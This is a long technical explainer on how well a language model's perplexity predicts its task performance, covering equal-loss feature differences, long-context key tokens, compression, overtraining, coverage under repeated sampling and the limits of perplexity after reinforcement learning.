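The most important condition is that the models were trained on the same text. When Krajewski and colleagues trained their models only on C4, scores on general questions still rose predictably with compute, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. For models trained on different text, the best substitute is to measure loss on new text that resembles the task, as Huang and colleagues did. A threshold such as 2.2 doesn't apply across such models, because it depends on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens.

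The task also needs to be neither too hard nor too easy for the models. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to runs that beat chance by at least five percentage points, because lower scores were too noisy. The general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues tested averaged above 80% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation, so their scores had little room to differ. The models' losses need to differ enough as well. Lourie, Hu and Cho found no trend on a set of yes-or-no questions when the losses were close together, but a trend became clearer when the losses covered a wider range.

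All of this evidence comes from base models, and mostly from standard training methods. Min found that one method of spreading training over many machines improved task scores without consistently lowering the loss. Post-training is a bigger change, and Huang and colleagues excluded post-trained models because such models are no longer optimized to predict arbitrary text.

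## Why can models with equal or better perplexity be less capable?

Two base models can have the same perplexity and still differ in ability, because perplexity is only an average over the tokens of a test text. One model may predict common words slightly better but do worse on the few words that answer a question. Its internal features may be less useful for other tasks, or its perplexity may be lower only because a more accurate model gives too much probability to its wrong predictions. Compressing a trained model to make it smaller and cheaper to run can also badly damage one ability while raising perplexity only slightly.

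### Equal loss, different features

Models trained on the same text usually have similar abilities at equal loss, but Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) produced exceptions in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated artificial training text from known probabilities, so they could calculate its entropy and tell when a model had reached the lowest possible loss. Their models filled in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one.

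For text generated by a random grammar, the lowest possible loss was 3.196. A transformer with 235 million parameters got very close to this with ordinary training. A second one got equally close, but its training included an extra objective meant to make its internal features less useful for other tasks. Liu and colleagues then froze both networks and trained a simple classifier on their features, a test known as a linear probe. The classifier had to identify grammatical units at particular places in a sentence's structure:

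| Source of the features | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The true probabilities themselves | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row shows what the classifier could do with only perfect predictions, which did not come from a trained network. The ordinary network had a slightly worse loss, but information about grammar was easier to extract from its features than from the probabilities alone.

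Larger models also did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss, and scores kept rising with more training after the loss had stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues tied these differences to flatness, which describes how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. If someone adds a small random number with variance s² to every parameter of a model at its lowest loss, the average rise is

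rise in loss ≈ (s² / 2) × Tr(H)

The trace of the Hessian, Tr(H), sums the curvature of the loss over all the parameters, so a lower trace means a flatter solution. On a third grammar task, the ordinary network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the network with the extra objective had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%.

Liu and colleagues also explained why ordinary training tends to find flat solutions. Each update uses a small random sample of text, and because the loss never reaches zero, the updates keep moving the parameters even among equally good solutions. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the parameters drift toward flatter solutions. A larger network can imitate any smaller one of the same design, so it has more solutions available, including flatter ones.

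If two models gave identical probabilities in every context, they would respond to every prompt the same way. The differences Liu and colleagues found therefore matter mainly when developers train a model further or use its internal features. Models of real text are also unlikely to be this close to the lowest possible loss.

### Cheaper training methods

*Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on real web text using several memory-saving methods. A low-rank approximation represents a large table of parameters as the product of two smaller ones. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 table holds a million numbers, while a 1,000-by-128 table and a 128-by-1,000 table together hold only 256,000. Some methods, such as CoLA, build the network from these smaller tables. Others, such as Fira, keep the full tables but save memory when calculating the updates.

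Shivagunde and colleagues trained models with 60, 130 and 350 million parameters, using ordinary training and five low-rank methods, including Fira, CoLA and SLTrain. Fira had the lowest perplexity at every size. For the largest models, its perplexity was 17.4, compared with 19.4 for ordinary training, 19.6 for CoLA and 20.6 for SLTrain. But CoLA had the highest average of the published scores on 11 tasks, at 43.4, followed by Fira and SLTrain at 42.8 each and ordinary training at 42.0.

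CoLA's lead depends on one reading comprehension test, ReCoRD, where it scored 55.5 and Fira scored 47.0. Without that test, Fira would have the higher average, 42.4 to 42.2. Fira also had the best score on four of the 11 tasks, more than any other method. The results are therefore poor evidence that CoLA produces a better model overall, but they show that a clear lead in perplexity can bring almost no lead in average score.

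Over 90 checkpoints, loss still predicted the average score well. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.873 for model sizes left out of the fit and 0.864 for training methods left out. Adding eight measures of the parameters and the network's internal activity raised the correlations to 0.913 and 0.895. The eight measures alone gave correlations of only 0.498 and 0.431.

The improvement may be partly an artefact. Shivagunde and colleagues picked measures that were related to the scores in the same direction at all three sizes, so the sizes they left out of the fit had already influenced the choice. They also trained each model only once. The study calculated several measures of flatness, but none is among the eight chosen.

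Flatness did no better in chemistry. For *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models to fill in masked symbols in text descriptions of molecules, then tested them on 36 tasks such as predicting a molecule's energy. The loss fell steadily with larger models, more data or longer training. Larger models usually did better on the tasks too, but adding more data soon stopped helping.

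Longer training could even hurt task performance. Sagawa and Kojima followed a model with 4.9 million parameters through four passes over its training data. On 26 of the 36 tasks, linear probes tended to do worse as the loss fell. The trace of the Hessian fell with the loss, so it could not be used to detect the decline. A measure that compares the directions in which pretraining and the task would move the parameters also failed to predict the results. Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing checkpoints on a small sample of the actual task. Their models were tiny by current standards and were not used to generate text, so this result may not apply to large language models.

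### A few tokens carry the answer

Suppose ten tokens in a document of 10,000 give the answer to a question, and a model can predict them only by using information from much earlier in the text. Model A gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.99 and has a loss of 2.00 bits on each remaining token. Model B gives each of the ten a probability of only 0.01 but has a loss of 1.98 bits on each remaining token. Model B has the lower perplexity, 3.96 compared with 3.99, but Model A would write the complete answer about 90% of the time, while Model B would almost never write it.

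In *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared perplexity with accuracy on LongEval, a test in which the model reads a long list of labelled lines, each with a number, and has to give the number from one of them. Most of the expected answer repeats words from the question. Perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the answer had almost no relation to it.

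Ordinary documents don't come with marked answers, so Fang and colleagues devised a way to pick out the tokens that matter. A strong model predicts every token twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. The benefit of the distant text is

gain = log P(token | full context) − log P(token | last 4,096 tokens)

A token counts as key if its gain is above 2, meaning that the distant text makes it more than seven times as probable, and its log probability with the full context is above −2, or a probability of about 14%. The second condition excludes tokens that remain hard to predict with the full text. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone.

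In a contract that names the buyer on its first and last pages, the second mention may well be key, while the words "shall not exceed" probably aren't. In a collection of US government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a gain above 2.

Fang and colleagues measured both kinds of perplexity for nine models on these reports and calculated their correlations with scores on three benchmarks for long texts:

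| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The result didn't depend much on which model selected the key tokens. The correlations above used tokens selected by a 72-billion-parameter model, and tokens selected by an 8-billion-parameter model gave −0.96, −0.89 and −0.90. But the method stopped working when each model selected its own key tokens.

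Part of the contrast may arise because the nine models come from several families that split text differently, which makes their ordinary perplexities hard to compare. But a training experiment also supports the explanation. When Fang and colleagues gave more weight to tokens that benefit from distant text, a Llama 2 model's accuracy on LongEval rose to 46% after 100 steps, compared with 24% with the ordinary loss. Gains on LongBench were much smaller, usually a point or two.

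Distant text matters for more than a few tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings. LongPPL counts only the few tokens that benefit a lot and leaves out the many that benefit a little.

LongPPL is a specialised measure. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out documents with fewer than ten key tokens because their scores were unstable. In a comparison of short reasoning methods, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL, and 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

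### A theorem about confident mistakes

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging can hide an error almost completely. In the task it studies, a model must copy a string of zeros and ones. The theorem covers transformers that predict the next token and encode positions in one of the usual ways. It assumes that the model always writes the more probable bit and that no probability falls below some fixed minimum.

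Suppose a model can copy every prefix of some infinite bit string, always giving the correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for every sufficiently large length, there is another string that the model copies incorrectly, even though its loss on that string is at most a tiny amount above −log(1 − γ). If the model is completely certain of the first string, its loss on these incorrectly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

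The proof changes one bit in a very long string. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues implies that this change hardly affects the transformer's probabilities, so it still writes the old bit. The penalty for this error may be large, but it has an upper limit, and the loss averages it over the whole string. A penalty of 10 bits in a 10,000-token string raises the loss by 0.001 bits per token.

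Veličković and colleagues saw the same effect in a small transformer and in Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model. They compared a string of 0s with a string of 0s ending in a single 1. As the strings got longer, the losses on the two converged, while the probability of correctly copying the final 1 collapsed. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes tried to end its answer early.

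The theorem doesn't give the length at which this starts to happen for a real model, or how many strings the model will get wrong. One wrong bit in 10,000 may not matter much in ordinary text, but it would in a password. The problem is again averaging, and Veličković and colleagues note that LongPPL might avoid it by scoring far fewer tokens.

### When the more accurate model loses

Their other argument applies even to a single yes-or-no prediction. Suppose that a model is right with frequency a and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its loss is then

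loss = −a × log c − (1 − a) × log(1 − c)

This formula gives the following results for three models:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 80% | 80% | 0.72 bits | 1.65 |
| Overconfident | 85% | 99% | 1.01 bits | 2.01 |
| Hesitant | 90% | 60% | 0.80 bits | 1.74 |

A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. The least accurate model has the lowest perplexity because it is the only well-calibrated one. The overconfident model's perplexity is slightly higher than 2, the perplexity of a coin toss, because each of its mistakes adds 6.6 bits to its total loss.

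By setting the losses of two models equal, Veličković and colleagues calculated the accuracy that a more confident model needs in order to match a rival with loss L. If its confidence is c′, that accuracy is

a′ = (−log(1 − c′) − L) / (log c′ − log(1 − c′))

Plotting the required accuracy against confidence gives a curve of equal perplexity, and any model below the curve has worse perplexity. At 99% confidence, a model needs an accuracy of 89.3% to match the well-calibrated model in the table. As confidence approaches 100%, so does the required accuracy. The curve can also slope downwards. If the hesitant model raised its confidence from 60% to 80%, its perplexity would improve even if its accuracy fell from 90% to 77%.

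Perplexity is the right measure here for someone who needs the probabilities themselves, for example to compress a file, but someone who only wants the most probable answer would choose the wrong model by using it. In this simple setting, adjusting the temperature, as in the speech recognition experiments, can match each model's confidence to its accuracy without changing its answers. The losses then become 0.72, 0.61 and 0.47 bits, which puts the models in order of accuracy. Real models are more confident about some tokens than others, so a single temperature can correct only part of the problem.

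Veličković and colleagues tested how often selecting by perplexity gives the wrong model. They trained a transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, like those in training, the correlation between loss and score was −0.94, so checkpoints with lower perplexity tended to score higher. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to score higher. The best-scoring checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

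This result comes from one small model on a task known to be hard for transformers, so it can't show how often the problem occurs in practice. The problem should be uncommon when developers compare base models on text that resembles their training data, because pretraining penalises poor calibration on such text. The strong correlation Huang and colleagues found across 31 public models also suggests that differences in confidence seldom give a much less capable model the better perplexity. The risk is greater when two models are nearly equal in ability, or when the test text is very different from their training data.

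### Compression damages some abilities more than others

Developers often compress a model after training. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, and pruning sets many parameters to zero. Both introduce errors that weren't present during training and so weren't corrected by it, and these errors affect some abilities more than others.

Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, compressed an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters in six ways. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and tested the model on financial tasks. Some required it to classify text, such as the sentiment of a sentence, and others mostly required calculations from reports and tables:

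| Version | Perplexity | Classification score | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant (8 bits) | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ (4 bits) | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ (4 bits) | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN (4 bits) | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT (half pruned) | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda (half pruned) | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

Perplexity ranked all six compressed versions correctly for classification. On numerical questions, GPTQ ranked second by perplexity but fourth in actual performance. AWQ had slightly higher perplexity but lost only 1.7 points on these questions, compared with 5.5 for GPTQ. Perplexity still ordered 13 of the 15 pairs correctly, and it clearly showed the severe damage from pruning.

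GPTQ's perplexity may be good partly because GPTQ uses a sample of text to decide how to round the parameters, and in this comparison the sample came from the same Wikipedia collection as the perplexity test. AWQ used the same sample, but only to set scaling factors, and RTN used no sample. Ye and colleagues compared perplexity with task scores on only one model, so the exact ranking may not hold for others.

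Perplexity can rank compressed models correctly and still understate how much knowledge they have lost. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) compared settings for quantising the numbers that a network passes between its layers. In 33 of 34 comparisons within the same model, the setting that raised perplexity more also caused the larger loss of factual knowledge. But at the best settings, perplexity rose by only 6% to 16%, while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10% to 23%. The models were six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that no other model in the study knew as one that all of them knew. Rare facts take up few tokens in ordinary text, so forgetting them adds little to the average loss from which perplexity is calculated.

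*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small models with similar perplexity can differ widely in how many rare words they can define. One compressed model with a perplexity of 24.8 could define 60.4% of the rare words in the test, while another with a perplexity of 25.0 could define only 29.1%. The two come from different families, so their perplexities may not be strictly comparable. Across nine heavily compressed models, those whose perplexity rose more also tended to lose more definitions (rank correlation 0.96). The change in perplexity from a model's own starting point was therefore a better guide than the perplexity itself.

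Pruning can also be tuned to protect particular abilities at the expense of general prediction. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026), a new method removed 20% of a Llama 3 model's parameters. The pruned model had a worse perplexity than one pruned with another method, Wanda (9.57 against 8.70), but scored 70.8% on difficult science questions, compared with 43.9% for the Wanda model. The Wanda model did better on mathematical word problems, by 72.1% to 65.4%, but with only 128 questions per task, this smaller difference could easily be chance.

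### Changed answers that cancel out

Even if perplexity and accuracy stay the same, a compressed model may answer many questions differently from the original. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues tested six kinds of quantisation, mostly on chat models. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, changes they call flips.

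Compression can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its accuracy. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so a small disturbance changes their wrong answers more easily, and some of those become right. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions right. If compression changes 5% of the right answers, the model loses 30. If it also changes 15% of the 400 wrong answers and half of those land on the right option, the model gains 30. Accuracy is still 60%, although 60 answers have flipped between right and wrong. Adding random noise to a model's parameters had much the same effect. On one set of mathematical word problems, accuracy went from 49.4% to 49.0% while 8.2% of the answers flipped.

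Changes in token probabilities can cancel out in the same way. If a model's losses on four tokens change from 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits to 2, 1, 4 and 1 bits, its perplexity is 4 both times. If the original model's probabilities were exactly right, any change to them would raise the expected loss, so the changes could not fully cancel out on average. But real models are imperfect, so some random changes improve their predictions.

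Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and compressed models' predictions at each token. This divergence can't be negative, so changes at different tokens can't cancel. On the MMLU exam questions, its rank correlation with the share of answers that flipped was 0.98.

A flip doesn't by itself show that a model has become less capable, since many flipped answers were already close to guesses. To check whether compression made answers worse, Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten. The largest Llama 2 model scored 7.43 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 afterwards. Some compressed versions of the smaller models scored higher than the originals, which the researchers attribute to inaccurate grading. They also read the largest model's answers and found that the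 4-bit version gave more rambling answers and often failed to follow instructions, even though its accuracy on MMLU was within one percentage point of the original's.

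## Is the lowest possible perplexity the right goal for training?

Minimising perplexity is the right goal for a model that only has to predict text, but a base model is mostly a starting point for post-training. The base model with the lowest perplexity doesn't always become the best assistant or agent. In recent experiments, some choices that raised the pretraining loss gave better results after fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning with the same loss function also made a model less likely to produce at least one correct answer over many attempts. Next-token prediction is still hard to replace, because a model can learn something from every token of almost any text.

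### What the loss rewards

A model reaches the lowest possible loss by giving each continuation the probability it has in human-written text. The loss gives no extra weight to continuations that are true, useful or well written. Suppose that 60% of the people who write about a question give the right answer, 30% make one common mistake and 10% make another. The best possible predictor gives the three answers those same probabilities, for a loss of 1.30 bits. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and each mistake 0.05 would answer the question better, but its loss would be 1.82 bits. Pretraining would push it back towards the mistakes, which is one way a model learns falsehoods by imitation.

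Always choosing the most probable continuation would avoid the mistakes in this example, but it works badly for longer text. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, although a typical sequence has about 30 tails. The all-heads sequence has a perplexity of 1.43 per flip and the typical one 1.84. Ordinary writing also contains many words that were not the most probable choice. In 2020, both Ari Holtzman and colleagues and Sean Welleck and colleagues found that models trained to maximise likelihood tended to generate predictable, repetitive text.

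In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found that repetitive text can have very low perplexity. They tested ways of making models write about a given subject, such as carrots. They used one language model to measure the perplexity of the text and a larger one to rate its fluency. The larger model's ratings matched people's about 85% of the time. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero. The share of distinct words in a text predicted fluency much better, with a correlation of 0.81. Of five examples in the paper, the one with the lowest perplexity (4.29) just repeated that carrots are carrots, while a well-written sentence about a rabbit dreaming of the sun had a perplexity of 17.47.

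Some of the methods often caused repetition, so the correlation might be stronger for ordinary output. The experiment also measured how predictable the generated text was, whereas pretraining minimises perplexity on text that people wrote. The result is a reason not to reward a model for writing predictable text, but it is little evidence against pretraining itself.

### When longer pretraining hurts

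A better predictor is not always a better starting point for post-training, though one would expect it to be. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found an exception in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of its pretraining to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the parameters) for each checkpoint.

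Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving on every task up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the model trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They argue that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its parameters. To test this, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, perplexity rose more in models trained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

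At first, more pretraining lowers the loss by more than it increases the damage from fine-tuning, but later the damage can grow faster than the loss falls. For example, if more pretraining lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.95 but raises the damage from 0.10 to 0.20, the loss after fine-tuning rises from 3.10 to 3.15.

They also proved that this happens in a simplified linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. If noise with variance γ² disturbs every parameter of a network of width d, learning another feature of strength σ changes the expected loss by at least

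(2dγ² − σ) × σ

Learning the feature lowers the loss by σ², but noise can then damage that feature, which adds 2dγ²σ to the loss. Once σ is below 2dγ², learning the remaining features makes the disturbed network worse.

A lower learning rate in fine-tuning reduces the damage, but the model may then learn the new task less well. Springer and colleagues didn't see the effect in OLMo-7B pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so larger models may need much more pretraining before it appears, if it appears at all. OLMo-1B's checkpoints also differed in learning rate as well as number of tokens, because its developers gradually lowered the rate during pretraining.

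### The role of the learning rate

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this decay, more than the number of tokens alone, makes models fragile. They added noise to checkpoints of five models and measured how much the predictions changed. The models became more sensitive to noise as the learning rate fell. For two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, developers had kept the rate constant until a final phase of decay, and sensitivity stayed flat until that phase, then rose sharply. The drop in SmolLM3's general ability after fine-tuning also became much larger at the same point. The timing fits the explanation, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the decay is the cause.

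Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect of decay directly. They pretrained models with and without it, then fine-tuned them all on the same instructions. The table compares the model without decay with the best result that any model with decay achieved on each measure:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Average score before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
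|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the higher loss means about 14% higher perplexity, but the model still did best after fine-tuning. The gains were small but went in the same direction in every comparison, including three with an extra stage of training before fine-tuning, where they ranged from 0.8 to 1.4 points.

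Learning-rate decay may not fully explain why overtrained models are more fragile. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and the ones trained on more tokens were still more fragile. But a longer run also takes more steps at low rates, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of decay from that of longer training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a 60-million-parameter model, but this is not independent confirmation because the two papers share authors.

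Watts and colleagues also tried a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low even after the most harmful small change:

minimise over θ: the maximum of L(θ + ε) over all changes ε no larger than ρ

Here θ is the parameters, L is the pretraining loss and ρ is the largest change considered. The method aims for the flatness that Liu and colleagues linked to more useful features at equal loss. Its pretraining loss was similar to or slightly worse than that of ordinary training. But when Watts and colleagues fine-tuned the 60-million-parameter models to the same loss on code, the loss on general text rose by 0.1 with this method and by 0.5 with ordinary training.

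Each step of this method takes about twice as much compute, so they also tried using it only at the end of training. They took a billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it with the method on another 50 billion. After fine-tuning on mathematics, this model lost 31% less of its general ability than one trained in the usual way.

Weight decay, another training setting, pulls parameters towards zero. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that models pretrained with stronger weight decay gained more from fine-tuning. The models in all these experiments still learned by predicting tokens, but a developer who chose settings only by pretraining loss would have rejected the constant learning rate and often the flatter solutions too.

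### Coverage

Reinforcement learning makes a different demand on the base model. It can make a correct answer more probable only if the model sometimes writes one. Coverage describes how reliably a model gives good answers enough probability for this to happen. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it as

Cov_N = P( π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N )

where x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the true distribution π, and π̂ is the model. Cov_N is the share of responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability, so lower is better. N corresponds to the number of attempts the model can make.

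The avoidable part of the loss is the average logarithm of the same ratio. Cov_N depends only on how often the ratio is very large, so two models can have the same loss and different coverage. In this example, each question has one correct answer, which the data always gives:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 1/8 on every question | 1/2 on three quarters of questions, 1/512 on the rest |
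| Average loss per answer | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Cov_N for N = 100 | 0% | 25% |
| Correct on the first attempt | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Correct at least once in 10 attempts | 74% | 75% |
| Correct at least once in 100 attempts | almost 100% | 79% |

Model B is much better for someone who wants a single answer, but Model A is better for someone who can sample many answers and check them, because it never gives a correct answer a very low probability.

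In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and an automatic check selects the best. An answer with probability p appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is small unless N is close to 1/p or larger. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed.

The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, though the theory there is less complete. With 16 attempts per question, Model A would write at least one correct answer 88% of the time. Model B would do so only 3% of the time on its hard questions, so training would rarely have a correct answer to reinforce.

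A low enough loss does guarantee good coverage. If D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence over a whole response, in nats, then

Cov_N ≤ D / log(N / e)

But D adds up over the tokens, so at 0.01 nats per token it reaches 10 nats for a 1,000-token response. To guarantee that Cov_N is at most 10%, N would then have to be about e¹⁰¹, far more attempts than anyone could make.

Next-token training does better than this guarantee suggests. If a model gives a response only 1/N of its true probability, its loss on that response is log N higher than the true distribution's. A model with many such responses is therefore unlikely to have the lowest loss on the training data. Chen, Huang and colleagues use this to prove that coverage can improve faster than the loss, with a bound that does not explicitly depend on response length. The proof assumes that some model of the kind being trained matches the data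 exactly. The data must also contain good answers to the task.

Choosing the model with the lowest loss can still be a mistake. When Chen, Huang and colleagues trained small models on a graph problem, divergence fell throughout training but coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest divergence was less successful over many attempts than a checkpoint they selected with a procedure designed for coverage. Outside such artificial tasks, nobody can calculate coverage exactly, because the true probabilities are unknown.

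### When fine-tuning makes a model too confident

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found that fine-tuning can create the same problem. They trained a Llama 3 base model with 8 billion parameters on 12,000 mathematics problems, using the ordinary next-token loss. The model had to give its answer directly, without any reasoning. They then counted how many of 500 new problems it solved at least once in a given number of attempts:

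| Passes through the training data | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

With more training, the model became better at answering on the first attempt but worse at finding a correct answer in many attempts. It gave more and more probability to its most likely answer, which was often wrong, so it kept repeating the same mistakes. The model saw the same problems up to four times, so the result is a reason to be careful about how long to train on this loss, but it doesn't show that lower held-out perplexity harms coverage. The effect was much milder when the training data included worked solutions. With those solutions, success within 64 attempts rose from 51.2% after one pass to 61.7% after three,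 then fell slightly to 60.9% after five.

Their correction trains the model for the number of attempts it will have. If p is the probability of the correct answer, the ordinary loss is −log p. The new loss is

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

This loss is the negative log probability of getting the answer right at least once in N attempts, so N = 1 gives the ordinary loss. With N = 256, the update for an answer with a probability of 0.1% is still 88% as strong as under the ordinary loss, but the update for an answer with a probability of 2% is only 3% as strong. The model therefore stops becoming more confident about answers it would find anyway, and harder problems have more influence on its training.

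After five passes through the worked solutions, an approximate version of this loss raised success within 64 attempts from 60.9% to 64.3%, but lowered success on the first attempt from 9.9% to 7.8%. Which loss is better therefore depends on how many attempts the model will have and whether anything can check the answers.

### Why next-token prediction is hard to replace

A model could in principle learn only from rewards for correct answers, without first learning to predict text, but it would almost never produce a correct answer to reward. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model choosing at random would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Even when the model succeeds, a reward for a right or wrong answer provides at most one bit of information about the whole response. Next-token prediction needs no labels and gives the model 1,000 corrections from a 1,000-token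 solution. Training also stays stable because the correct tokens don't depend on what the model writes.

Several newer methods try to keep these advantages while encouraging models to reason or plan ahead. *RLP* (2025) rewards a model during pretraining for reasoning before it predicts, without a separate program to check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason about the next segment of a text and uses the real segment as the correct answer. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on a few selected tokens and ordinary prediction for most of the easier ones. *LightMTP* (2026), like some other methods, trains a model to predict several future tokens instead of only the next one. Related proposals have the model predict a summary of the text to come or a more abstract concept.

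Methods like these can use more compute per token of training text, especially if the model writes out its reasoning. A comparison on the same amount of text would therefore favor them, so it is fairer to compare methods at equal compute.

In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared how much compute diffusion models and next-token models need to predict text equally well. Diffusion models learn to fill in hidden tokens, and they can generate text faster because they can write several tokens at once. An earlier study had estimated that they need 16 times as much compute as next-token models. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models and found a smaller gap. A diffusion model that could fill in tokens anywhere in a text needed 12.8 times as much compute. The best design that worked through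 the text in blocks of 32 tokens needed 7.8 times as much, and with blocks of 4 tokens it needed 3.0 times as much.

This comparison favours next-token models because it uses the quantity that next-token training minimises directly. A developer might accept somewhat worse prediction in return for faster generation. But Wang and colleagues also found that better prediction carried over to higher benchmark scores, so the extra compute does more than lower perplexity.

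## How much ability does perplexity miss after reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores a great deal without changing its base model's perplexity. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly identical pretraining loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher on an index of general ability, roughly a year's progress for the best models. Among open models that reason before they answer, scores at a fixed perplexity have risen about half as fast as the best scores. A better base model still helps, but its loss doesn't measure what the later training adds.

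### Why the loss stays the same

Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't reflect any ability the model gains afterwards. Measuring the loss again after reinforcement learning wouldn't fix this, because writing answers that earn a reward is a different skill from predicting other people's text. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on a certain kind of problem from 5% to 60%. A held-out file of ordinary code contains no such problem, so its tokens may be no easier to predict than before.

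Longer reasoning adds ability that perplexity, by design, does not measure. Suppose a model gives the correct product of two three-digit numbers a probability of 5% if it has to answer at once. If it writes out the calculation in eight steps and gets each step right 98% of the time, it will reach the correct product 85% of the time. But on a page that prints only the product, its loss on that product is still 4.3 bits, because a perplexity test gives the model no chance to work anything out first. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not reduce the model's perplexity.

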